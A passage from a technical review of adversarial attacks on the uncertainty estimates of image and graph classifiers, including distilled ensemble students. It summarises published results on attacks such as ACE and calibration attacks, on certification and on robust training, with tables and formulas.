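| Accuracy of the system's labels | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The first attack multiplies the reviewers' work by more than five, which can also let errors through. If they can handle only 1,000 images a day and the rest go through unchecked, they see about 18% of the queue and catch about 73 of its 400 errors. The other 327 get through, along with the 100 that the system would have missed anyway.

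The second attack multiplies the accepted errors by five and alters only 4% of the images. An alert operator might notice that the number of referrals falls, but the attacker can hide this by also raising the uncertainty of 400 correct predictions. The reviewers then get their usual 1,000 images and find no errors, so the classifier appears to be working well.

### Reversing the ranking on ImageNet

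*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces the combined attack, ACE ("attack on confidence estimation"). ACE computes the gradient of the predicted class's confidence once and takes one signed step, as FGSM does. The step is meant to lower that confidence if the prediction is correct and raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the label changes, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it leaves the image unchanged.

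In the white-box setting, the attacker uses the target's own gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker uses gradients from ten ResNet50 networks and queries the target only for its predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv tested five pretrained architectures on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They report AURC multiplied by 1,000, so the clean value of 69.1 for EfficientNetB0 means an average selective risk of 6.91%. EfficientNetB0's accuracy was 77.67% in every test below.

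| Budget (maximum norm) | AURC × 1,000, black-box | AURC × 1,000, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| 0.00005 | – | 81.0 |
| 0.0005 | 78.8 | 291.5 |
| 0.005 | 185.1 | 553.3 |
| 0.05 | 300.9 | – |

Two reference points help in reading these values. Random uncertainty gives an average selective risk equal to the error rate e, here 0.2233, or 223.3 on the table's scale. If every error ranks above every correct answer, the selective risk is 1 until coverage reaches e and then falls as e divided by coverage, which gives

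worst AURC = e (1 − ln e) = 0.558

The black-box result of 300.9 is therefore worse than random, and the white-box result of 553.3 is within 1% of the worst possible. Under the white-box attack, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions would have been wrong.

The budgets are small but not equally realistic. Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255 (about 0.004). A budget of 0.005 is slightly more than one step, but saving the image would normally erase a change of 0.0005. The smallest budgets therefore suit an attacker who can alter pixel values after the software has loaded the image. The largest budget, 0.05, exceeds the 8/255 (about 0.031) usually used for CIFAR-10, although ACE's halving reduced the average perturbation for EfficientNetB0 to 0.029.

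ACE is also a fairly weak attack, since it takes only one step. For some networks, a budget of 0.05 did less harm than 0.005 at high coverage, probably because the longer step overshot. A multi-step version might do more damage within the same budget.

Galil and El-Yaniv then attacked deep ensembles of ResNet50 networks in the white-box setting. The last column gives the value for a random ranking, which equals the error rate.

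| Target | Clean | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 239.9 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 228.0 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 223.9 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 221.8 |

Larger ensembles resisted the attack better at both budgets. At 0.0005, the single network's uncertainty already ranked predictions worse than random, while the uncertainty of all three ensembles still ranked them usefully. At 0.005, the AURC was about eight times its clean value for every target, and the ensembles' remaining advantage is of little practical use. A distilled student has one set of weights, so it would probably behave more like the single network than like an ensemble.

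Knowing the target's architecture helped the black-box attacker. Against an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks at a budget of 0.005, perturbations made using other ResNet50 networks raised AURC from 63.8 to 279.1, while those made using a mixture of other architectures raised it to 182.1.

The attacker does not need to target the uncertainty measure that the system reports. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a Monte Carlo dropout network whose uncertainty was the entropy over 30 runs. At a budget of 0.005, attacking this entropy directly gave an AURC of 587.6. Attacking the softmax confidence, with dropout switched off, did more damage, giving an AURC of 622.9. The gap was wider when the reported uncertainty was the variance across ten runs, with 453.2 for the direct attack and 624.3 for the softmax attack. A complicated uncertainty measure therefore gives little protection if it depends on the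 same features as the softmax.

SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns when to abstain, was vulnerable too. On CIFAR-10, a version that accepted 64.8% of images had an error rate of 0.12% on them. An attack on its softmax at a budget of 0.005 raised that rate to 7.96% and left overall accuracy unchanged at 94.83%.

### Making every prediction look certain

ACE needs the true labels because it treats correct and wrong predictions differently. The overconfidence attack that Ledda and colleagues tested does not, since it lowers the uncertainty of everything. A simple way to do this is to minimise

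−log p̄_c(x + δ)

where c is the class the system already predicts and p̄ is the average over ensemble members or dropout runs. They call this the stabilising attack. It needs no explicit label constraint, because raising the probability of the leading class moves the image away from the decision boundary. A second attack minimises the variance of the predictions directly.

Both attacks used 150 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Neither reduced accuracy, and the stabilising attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the direct attack on variance did. This fits Galil and El-Yaniv's finding that the softmax is often the better target.

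Ledda and colleagues also tried pushing the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class. Uncertainty rose as the image approached and crossed the decision boundary, and fell only afterwards. Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack also targets both the label and the uncertainty. An attacker who wants only low uncertainty doesn't have to move the image across the boundary, and so needs a smaller budget.

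To test the effect on rejection, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the network had never learned. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images removed mostly the unfamiliar ones. As the allowed perturbation of the unfamiliar images grew, the system began to reject the familiar images first.

Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find that the five-member deep ensemble was the least robust method. At 8/255, the attacks cut its variance to around 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. This result is not directly comparable with Galil and El-Yaniv's ImageNet results, which seem to contradict it. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, mostly at much smaller budgets, and scored the ranking of predictions. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, whose random noise prevents the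 runs from agreeing completely however strong the attack. Dropout's remaining variance of 10⁻⁴ is useful only if it is still high compared with the variance for ordinary images. In both studies, an ensemble of five gave little protection once the budget was large enough.

Ledda and colleagues' results for deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) are closer to a distilled student's situation, because DUQ also needs only one run. It measures uncertainty by the distance between an image's features and the nearest class centre. The attack took only ten steps because there was no random sampling to average over, and even small perturbations quickly made the uncertainty unreliable on unfamiliar images. They left underconfidence attacks for later work.

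AURC would not measure all of the harm from an attack like this one. It depends only on the order of the predictions by uncertainty, so it would not change if an attack lowered every uncertainty by the same amount. But a system with a fixed threshold would start accepting predictions it used to reject.

### Choosing a whole predictive distribution

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose the prediction that the system should report. They have two versions. The first moves an average quantity towards a target value. To raise entropy, the target is a probability of 1/K for every class:

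minimise Σₖ (p̄ₖ(x + δ) − 1/K)²

The second chooses a complete target distribution t and minimises the KL divergence from the prediction to it:

minimise KL(t ‖ p̄(x + δ)) = Σₖ tₖ log (tₖ / p̄ₖ(x + δ))

A uniform t raises the entropy. Any class whose probability is near zero makes the divergence large, so the attack has to spread probability over all the classes. A t with all its probability on one class c lowers the entropy. The objective then reduces to −log p̄_c, which is the same as the stabilising attack if c is the current prediction.

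Arce and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained on handwritten digits. The unfamiliar images were letters from A to J. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the first version raised the entropy of digits so much that entropy was nearly useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but the same budget still nearly removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters. On an equal mixture of digits and letters, selective accuracy fell sharply at every threshold.

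The attacks were not required to preserve the label, so some labels may have changed, particularly when the target was uniform. The network was also tiny, and it is unclear how much of the result would apply to a large image classifier.

### Calibration attacks

Other researchers describe the same threat in terms of calibration. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, keep the label fixed and minimise one of two quantities, where k is the predicted class:

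- underconfidence: pₖ(x + δ) − max_{j≠k} pⱼ(x + δ)
- overconfidence: 1 − pₖ(x + δ)

The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on errors, as ACE does. In the ideal case for the attacker, every error has confidence 1 and every correct prediction has confidence 1/K, where K is the number of classes. At accuracy q, the calibration error is then (1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K), or 1 − q/K. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy could reach a calibration error of 91%.

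The main tests used a version of Square Attack. The target here is a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 (all values in %):

| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 5.2 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5 | 54.0 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6 | 12.4 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2 | 60.6 |

The overconfidence attack looks mild only because calibration error is a poor measure of its damage. If every prediction has a confidence of 1, the confidence carries no information, but the calibration error is only as high as the error rate, which is 11.9% here. On a Vision Transformer, the same attack lowered the calibration error from 6.4% to 4.3% because the network was underconfident before the attack. Monitoring calibration, like monitoring accuracy, can therefore miss an attack.

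Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. Starting from about 90% confidence, the attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it to 99%. Much of this difference arises because the increase requires a larger change in the logits. With two classes, the logit gap changes by 0.81 between 90% and 80% confidence, but by 2.4 between 90% and 99%. The same asymmetry may partly explain why Arce and colleagues found entropy easier to raise than to lower.

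Attacks that leave the label unchanged can also be harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, a detector of unusual frequency patterns had an AUROC of 100% against the ordinary Square Attack, but 70.5% against its underconfidence version and 52.3% against its overconfidence version. But on traffic signs, the same detector's AUROC stayed above 94% against all the PGD versions.

Keeping the label fixed is much harder for an attacker who cannot query the target. Obadinma and colleagues computed underconfidence perturbations on the Vision Transformer and applied them to an ensemble that averages its predictions with those of a ResNet-50. The PGD version lowered the ensemble's average confidence from 92.0% to 63.7%, with a calibration error of only 4.8%. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, so accuracy must have fallen to between 59% and 69%, which an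 accuracy monitor would have caught. An attacker who has only the teacher and transfers perturbations to the student would face the same difficulty, unless they can check the student's labels as ACE does.

Another weakness of the underconfidence objective, noted in *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that it only closes the gap between the two leading classes. A ten-class prediction split evenly between two classes has a gap of zero, but its entropy is less than a third of the maximum. The paper instead minimises the KL divergence to a uniform prediction, which is equivalent to maximising entropy. An attacker who wants high total uncertainty should use this objective too.

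The attack targets graph neural networks, which classify items such as bank accounts partly by their links to other items. The attacker adds or removes links. One link can be enough to change the label, so the method searches for changes that lower the confidence and are unlikely to change the label. It kept the label and lowered the confidence in all 100 test cases, by 0.364 on average. An older gradient method with the two-class objective succeeded in 76 cases, with an average reduction of 0.285. In the paper's example, a fraudster links an account to both honest and fraudulent users, and its fraud score falls from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraud", but the score may be too low for the system to act without a manual check.

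### What a certificate can guarantee

All these results come from particular attacks, and a stronger one might do more damage. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, try to bound the damage from any perturbation within a given budget. In their experiments, an attack with a budget of 2/255 lowered the probability of the true class without changing the prediction, which raised the calibration error of a ResNet50 on ImageNet from 3.70% to 47.23%. Adversarial training reduced the problem but did not remove it. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports an attack under which an adversarially trained model did worse than an undefended one.

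The method relies on randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and combines the network's outputs. One can prove that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean size changes the combined classifier's label, and that its confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

These limits give an exact formula for the worst Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score is worst when every correct prediction has confidence l and every error has confidence u. Suppose nine of ten predictions are correct, each with a confidence of 0.9 and limits of 0.7 and 0.97. The tenth is wrong, with a confidence of 0.6 and an upper limit of 0.85. The Brier score is 0.045 without an attack and at worst 0.153 with one.

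Calibration error is harder to bound because opposite mistakes in the same confidence bin cancel out. If a correct and a wrong prediction both have a confidence of 0.7, the gaps between correctness (1 or 0) and confidence are +0.3 and −0.7, which average to −0.2. An attacker may increase the error by moving the two predictions into different bins, so finding the worst case requires searching over all assignments of predictions to bins. Emde and colleagues do this with an approximate solver, which may miss the true maximum, so their result estimates the worst case without guaranteeing a bound.

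For smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, the estimated worst-case calibration error was 10.9% at a Euclidean budget of 0.05 and 49.3% at 0.5, about the standard budget. The method may overestimate the error, since real perturbations may be unable to reach the limits for all images at once.

The confidence limits l and u also bound total uncertainty when a classifier measures it by the entropy of its probabilities. If l is at least 0.5, the entropy lies between h(u) and h(l) + (1 − l) log(K − 1), where h is the two-class entropy. With ten classes and limits of 0.7 and 0.97, the entropy can range from 0.13 to 1.27 nats. If the system abstains above 0.5 nats, these bounds don't determine whether it would abstain, even though the label is certified.

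Certifying a distilled student by smoothing would also take far more computation than distillation saves. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, while a five-member ensemble needs five runs per image.

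## What happened when distilled classifiers were attacked?

Only two studies seem to have attacked distilled uncertainty-aware classifiers directly, both first published in 2020. One attacked students trained by Bayesian Dark Knowledge, a form of ED, and recorded only whether the label changed. The other attacked both the labels and the uncertainty of an EDD student, but did not test the student's teacher or ordinary networks. So nobody seems to have compared the uncertainty of a single network, an ensemble and its student under the same attack.

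### Bayesian Dark Knowledge under label attacks

*Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* compares three classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10: an ordinary network, an ensemble of networks sampled during one noisy training run, and a student network distilled from that ensemble. For each dataset, all the networks share one small architecture with two convolutional layers. Sampling ran for a million steps and kept one network in every hundred after a warm-up period, so the full ensemble could have nearly 10,000 members.

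The study used FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks in the maximum norm, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST and from 0.005 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 range includes the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). The study measured the share of attacks that succeeded, using only images that every model had classified correctly beforehand.

The ensemble was much harder to attack than the ordinary network, and adding members made it harder still. The student was only slightly harder to attack than the ordinary network. Adding more random noise to the distillation images helped a little but made the student less accurate on clean images. The study concludes that distillation failed to capture how the ensemble behaves away from the training data. One would expect this if matching the ensemble's outputs on the training images leaves the student's gradients mostly undetermined.

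However, the gap between ensemble and student may be smaller than it looks, because the study seems to have attacked the ensemble with the wrong gradient. Its printed formula is the plain mean of the members' loss gradients:

∇L = (1/K) Σₘ ∇Lₘ

The correct gradient gives more weight to members that still assign the true class a high probability. If the code follows the printed formula, the ensemble faced a weaker attack than the student, whose gradient is that of a single network. Feng and colleagues found the same mistake in the code behind another claim of Bayesian robustness. Nobody seems to have re-run the experiment with the correct gradient, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

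The study chose its formula partly to save memory, since one can compute the members' gradients one at a time and add them up. The correct attack allows the same saving. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, and

sign ∇(−log p̄) = −sign Σₘ ∇pₘ

where pₘ is member m's probability for the true class. The attacker only has to add up the gradients of the probabilities instead of the gradients of the losses.

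The comparison between the student and the ordinary network doesn't have this problem, because both are single networks with exact gradients. The best-supported finding is therefore that learning from a Bayesian ensemble gave the student little protection. The study did not measure uncertainty, so it is unknown whether the student's predictions had high entropy when it was fooled.

### An EDD student and three other Dirichlet networks

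Kopetzki and colleagues provide nearly all the direct evidence on uncertainty. They tested four networks that output Dirichlet distributions:

- The EDD student, which they call DDNet, learned from five networks. They chose this number after trying 2, 5, 10 and 20.
- EvNet is the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues, which learns from class labels alone.
- PriorNet also trains on unfamiliar images, for which it learns to output a flat Dirichlet. The unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 came from CIFAR-100.
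- PostNet estimates how common an image's features were in the training data and lowers the concentration when they were rare.

The study used VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10. It also used MNIST and two tabular datasets: Segment, which describes small regions of photographs, and Sensorless Drive, which describes the currents in an electric motor. All results are averages over five training runs.

The study used three measures of uncertainty: the concentration α₀, the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, and the epistemic part of total uncertainty. A low α₀ means high uncertainty. Differential entropy is low when the distribution is tightly concentrated and highest when it is flat. The study did not use total uncertainty itself, which can behave differently because it doesn't depend on the concentration.

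The figures below come from the October 2020 version of the study. A revised version appeared at a conference in 2021. Charpentier (2024), who co-wrote the study, describes the revised experiments in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* and gives the attack budget in the Euclidean norm. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 is close to the standard for CIFAR-10.

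This is the accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD label attacks (in %):

| Network | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDD student | 86.1 | 73.9 | 59.1 | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| EvNet | 89.8 | 71.7 | 48.8 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| PostNet | 89.5 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| PriorNet | 88.2 | 77.8 | 68.4 | 54.0 | 37.9 |

The EDD student was the least accurate network on clean images but was more accurate than EvNet and PostNet at attack budgets from 0.1 to 0.5. It had lost this advantage by a budget of 1.0. At that budget, it classified 14.6% of images correctly under FGSM, about ten times its accuracy under PGD, so testing with only FGSM, the weaker attack, would have overstated its robustness.

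PriorNet was clearly the most robust. Charpentier suggests that training on unfamiliar images works as a kind of robust training. But at a budget of 4.0, PriorNet's accuracy was 46.8% under FGSM and only 5.1% under PGD. Such a large difference means the gradient at the clean image was a poor guide to the loss further away, and a stronger attack might lower PriorNet's other figures too.

### How to read the scores

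Kopetzki and colleagues report most of their uncertainty results as AUPRC. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positives (the items to be picked out). The lowest possible AUPRC also depends on this share and is above zero.

Let q be the share of positives, and suppose every positive ranks below every negative. Going down the ranking, precision is zero until all the negatives have passed. After a further share t of the items, all of them positives, precision is t/(1 − q + t). Averaging this over the positives gives

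worst AUPRC = (1/q) ∫₀^q t/(1 − q + t) dt = 1 + ((1 − q)/q) ln(1 − q)

With an even mix of positives and negatives, the lowest possible score is 30.7%, so a score of 31% means the ranking is almost completely backwards. Someone who knew this could reverse it and get nearly every item right.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

One test measures whether the network is more certain about its correct predictions than about its errors. The correct predictions appear to be the positives, since the scores fall towards zero as accuracy does. If the errors were the positives, the scores would rise towards 100%. Unless the ranking is perfect, this kind of score falls with accuracy even if the ranking is as good as before, so the reported values are hard to interpret without the reference points beside them.

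This table adds them for the EDD student on CIFAR-10 (in %). A random ranking's score equals the accuracy, and the formula above gives the worst score.

| Budget | Accuracy, and random score | Worst score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1 | 68.1 | 97.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 52.6 | 91.8 |
| 0.2 | 59.1 | 38.1 | 78.3 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 11.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Much of the drop from 97.6% to 18.1% comes from the drop in accuracy rather than from worse uncertainty estimates. At a budget of 0.2, the student's certainty was still clearly useful, at 78.3% compared with 59.1% for guessing. At 0.5 it was slightly worse than guessing. At 1.0 it was about as bad as it could be, but only 1.5% of the predictions were still correct, so this last figure rests on few images.

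The reversal makes sense for a strong label attack, which tends to leave the images that are still classified correctly close to the decision boundary and push many of the others far past it.

Comparing each score with its reference points also changes how the four networks rank. At a budget of 0.5, all four scored below their random values. PriorNet had the highest score, 37.6%, but this was close to 33.9%, the worst possible score at its accuracy of 54.0%, so its certainty was almost completely misleading. The EDD student scored lower, at 18.1%, but was much nearer to its random value. EvNet's 10.2% was also near its random value of 11.5%, while PostNet's 7.8% was near its worst possible score of 6.9%.

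The October 2020 version gives identical CIFAR-10 figures for differential entropy and concentration in this test, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The FGSM results give slightly different clean scores for differential entropy, which suggests the duplicated figures belong to concentration. The mix-up hardly affects the conclusion. With epistemic uncertainty, the student's scores at budgets of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 were 96.9%, 18.8% and 0.8%.

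### Telling attacked images from clean ones

Kopetzki and colleagues also tested whether high uncertainty reveals that an image is under attack. The lowest scores for this test are 30.7% and 30.8%, which matches the floor for an even mix of clean and attacked images, and random guessing then gives 50%. These are the EDD student's results with concentration as the measure (in %):

| Budget | MNIST accuracy | MNIST detection | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 detection |
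|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.1 | 52.7 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| 0.2 | 98.8 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 64.7 | 20.5 | 57.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.6 | 78.4 | 1.5 | 38.7 |
| 2.0 | 48.8 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| 4.0 | 0.2 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, detection improved slightly at first as the attack budget grew, then fell far below chance. At a budget of 4.0, the classifier was more certain about almost every attacked image than about almost every clean one. On MNIST, detection kept improving up to a budget of 2.0 and was still good at 4.0, where the classifier mislabeled nearly every attacked image.

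The two datasets look more alike at budgets that have a similar effect on accuracy. In both, detection was best when the attack made the classifier mislabel roughly half the images. The same happened on Segment, where the detection score peaked at 86.0% at a budget of 0.2, with accuracy at 45.7%. On Sensorless Drive, even the smallest budget cut accuracy to 12.4%, and detection was already below chance.

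The EDD student's loss helps explain this. Since αₖ = exp(zₖ), the cross-entropy on the true class y is

L = ln α₀ − z_y

An attacker can raise this loss by lowering the correct class's logit or by raising the others, and raising them increases the concentration. Suppose there are two classes and the attack moves their logits by equal amounts in opposite directions:

| Logits (correct, wrong) | Loss | Concentration α₀ |
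|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 0.007 | 149 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 0.69 | 24 |
| 0, 5 | 5.0 | 149 |
| −2, 7 | 9.0 | 1,097 |

As the attack moves the input toward the decision boundary, the concentration falls and the attack becomes easier to detect. Beyond the boundary, the concentration rises again and eventually exceeds its value on the clean input. Total uncertainty would rise before the boundary and fall after it in this example, so it would probably have failed on CIFAR-10 as well, but the study didn't measure it.

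The MNIST results also show that the student's concentration can be a good indicator of whether an image has been attacked but a poor indicator of whether its predicted label is right. At a budget of 2.0, concentration separated attacked digits from clean ones with a score of 91.9%. Among the attacked digits, it separated right predictions from wrong ones with a score of only 51.1%, compared with 48.8% for guessing.

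FGSM attacks were easier to detect than PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, the student's detection score, this time using differential entropy, rose to 76.5% under FGSM at a budget of 4.0, while PGD reduced it to the minimum at the same budget. Single networks and ensembles showed the same difference between the two attacks.

PostNet's epistemic uncertainty reached a detection score of 80.7% against PGD label attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4.0. Kopetzki and colleagues' conclusion that none of the four networks can detect these attacks with any measure is therefore slightly too strong. But at the standard budget of 0.5, PostNet's score was 50.0%, so it would not have helped against an ordinary attack. The EDD student had no comparable success at the larger budget, where its epistemic uncertainty scored 31.3%.

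### Attacks on the student's uncertainty

The study tested uncertainty attacks on a task in which the network should be more uncertain about unfamiliar images (photographs of house numbers from SVHN) than about familiar ones (CIFAR-10). One attack raised the differential entropy of the CIFAR-10 images, and the other lowered that of the house numbers. Each attack left the other set of images clean. The table gives AUROC (in %).

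| Network | Clean | Familiar attacked, 0.2 | Familiar attacked, 0.5 | Familiar attacked, 1.0 | Unfamiliar attacked, 0.2 | Unfamiliar attacked, 0.5 | Unfamiliar attacked, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDD student | 87.0 | 63.6 | 29.3 | 6.1 | 66.1 | 26.2 | 5.1 |
| EvNet | 88.0 | 51.7 | 24.6 | 15.5 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| PostNet | 87.0 | 56.3 | 30.2 | 20.2 | 54.3 | 33.5 | 30.3 |
| PriorNet | 62.4 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 3.6 | 35.6 | 14.8 | 6.6 |

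The EDD student was the most robust of the four at a budget of 0.2 in both tests. At 0.5, its AUROC was worse than chance, and at 1.0 it did much worse than EvNet and PostNet. At 4.0, its AUROC was 0.4% when the attacker changed the familiar images and 0.1% when the attacker changed the unfamiliar ones.

The AUPRC for the same attacks fell from 82.8% to 15.4%. That is the lowest possible score if the CIFAR-10 images are the positives, since CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and SVHN has 26,032, which makes the share of positives, q, 0.278. The study describes the unfamiliar images as the positives, but the lowest possible score would then be 50.8%, and the reported scores are far below that. AUROC is the safer guide here. When the familiar images were attacked at 0.5, the student's AUPRC was 28.9%, just above the random value of 27.8%, but its AUROC of 29.3% shows that the ranking was mostly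 reversed.

Attacks on handwritten digits needed much larger budgets. When the unfamiliar images were Japanese characters and the attacker changed the digits, the EDD student's AUROC fell from 99.2% to 97.3% at a budget of 0.5 and to 58.2% at 2.0. When the attacker changed the characters instead, AUROC was still 89.1% at 2.0. Testing on digits alone would therefore have made the method look far better than it is.

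On the measurement datasets, the EDD student's uncertainty estimates failed even without an attack. Its AUROC for detecting classes absent from its training data was 21.0% on Sensorless Drive and 4.1% on Segment, so it usually assigned higher certainty to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. EvNet scored 74.2% and 91.2% on the same tests.

*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports a more recent failure of this kind. Its classifiers sort encrypted network traffic into 100 classes and should flag unknown kinds of traffic. An EDD student was the worst detector in the comparison when using the energy score as its uncertainty measure, which for this type of network is closely related to the concentration. The members of the teacher ensemble disagreed little, so there was little spread for the student to learn, and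 the paper warns against taking the result as a refutation of EDD. The test included no attacks, but an attacker would need little effort to get unfamiliar inputs past a student that already ranks them badly.

### Certificates and robust training

Kopetzki and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to certify the decision between "familiar" and "unfamiliar". They applied a threshold to the differential entropy of each noisy copy of an image, then took the most common answer. An image counts as certifiably correct if this answer is right and no perturbation below a certain size can change it.

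They repeated the test after adding one of three kinds of altered images to the training data: images with random noise, images from label attacks, or images from attacks on differential entropy. The table shows the percentage of images that were certifiably correct for the EDD student, where σ is the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. The familiar images are from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones are from SVHN.

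| Added to training | Familiar, σ = 0.1 | Unfamiliar, σ = 0.1 | Familiar, σ = 0.2 | Unfamiliar, σ = 0.2 | Familiar, σ = 0.5 | Unfamiliar, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7 | 27.9 | 88.7 | 8.7 | 53.0 | 77.6 |
| Random noise | 68.6 | 86.3 | 58.0 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 45.1 |
| Label attacks | 49.0 | 45.4 | 33.8 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Uncertainty attacks | 37.1 | 81.5 | 4.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

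A classifier can score highly on one kind of image by giving every image the same answer. At σ = 0.5, two of the students called every image unfamiliar, so they were certifiably right about all the house numbers and none of the CIFAR-10 photographs. One of them also has the largest average certified radius in the table, 1.91, because perturbing an image never changes its answer.

Random noise gave the best balance for the EDD student, which isn't surprising because smoothing shows the network noisy images and only this student had been trained on them. At σ = 0.1, the ordinary student was certifiably wrong on another 35.1% of images, meaning that it misclassified them without any attack and no small change to them would have corrected the answer.

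Adding label attacks to the training data barely helped against PGD. At a budget of 0.5, the student's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 23.6%, and its score for detecting attacks rose from 57.3% to 60.8%. Against uncertainty attacks on the unfamiliar images, its AUPRC rose from 20.8% to 28.3%, which is about what random guessing would score. These gains are far smaller than a single network usually gets from adversarial training, so the weak results may be due as much to the training recipe as to the Dirichlet output.

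Training had a larger effect on certificates for the class label. At σ = 0.1, the share of CIFAR-10 images with a certifiably correct label rose from 31.7% to 41.7% when training used label attacks, and to 49.2% when it used uncertainty attacks. Oddly, training with uncertainty attacks helped the label more than training with label attacks did, and the study doesn't explain why.

In the 2021 version, Kopetzki and colleagues were more hopeful about smoothing. They still found that adversarial training had only a minor effect, but they reported that a new method, median smoothing, made the Dirichlet networks significantly more robust. Median smoothing takes the median uncertainty over the noisy copies instead of a vote between two answers, so it bounds the uncertainty value itself.

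The limits come from a property of Gaussian noise. If the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance ε, the new median must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the uncertainties for the original image's noisy copies, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When ε is half of σ, for example, the median must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles. This guarantee is more useful when the uncertainty varies less across the copies.

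### Credal and Gaussian students

There seems to be no published attack on a credal student or a Gaussian-distilled student as of December 2026, although one would be easy to miss. The nearest recent work concerns networks trained on labels rather than by an ensemble teacher. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses PGD in the Euclidean norm to attack an evidential network trained on handwritten digits. In its example, the network assigns more and more evidence to a picture of clothing as the perturbation grows, when it should abstain. A modified version of the network keeps the evidence low.

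Wang and colleagues tested the CED student on house numbers and corrupted images, and it did well on both. Good results on such tests don't establish that a student can withstand an attack. In Kopetzki and colleagues' study, for example, the EDD student also separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers well when the images were clean, with an AUROC of 87.0%, but an attack at the standard budget reduced the AUROC to below 30%.

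Corruption and attack differ largely in the direction of the change they make to an image. Suppose an output responds linearly to small changes in the image, with gradient w. A random perturbation of Euclidean length r typically changes the output by about r‖w‖/√n, where n is the number of input values. An attacker who follows the gradient with a perturbation of the same length changes it by r‖w‖, which is larger by a factor of √n, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

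Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 per colour value has a Euclidean length of about 2.2, more than four times the standard attack budget of 0.5, but it typically changes the output by only 0.04‖w‖. An attacker who uses the full budget changes it by 0.5‖w‖, over twelve times as much. Blur and fog don't change images in random directions, and they may disturb some outputs more than noise does. But the corruption scores average over many images and types of damage, while an attacker looks for the worst case on each image.

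A credal student's interval widths give an attacker another target. They are separate outputs from the predicted probabilities, so it may be possible to change one without the other. Suppose the student predicts (0.7, 0.3) with β′ = 0.5 and a width of 0.4 for each class. The intervals are 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, and the epistemic part is 0.368. If an attack shrinks the widths to zero and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, the total falls to 0.611, and the epistemic part, which gave CED its best detection scores in the main tests, falls to zero.

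Anyone who runs this test will have to take care with the gradients. Total uncertainty is the solution to an optimisation problem, for which Wang and colleagues suggest a general-purpose solver, and standard attack software can't compute gradients through one. A failed attack could then be another case of gradient masking. Fortunately, the problem has a simple solution. The most uncertain prediction within the intervals gives every class the same probability c, except where a class's interval does not contain c:

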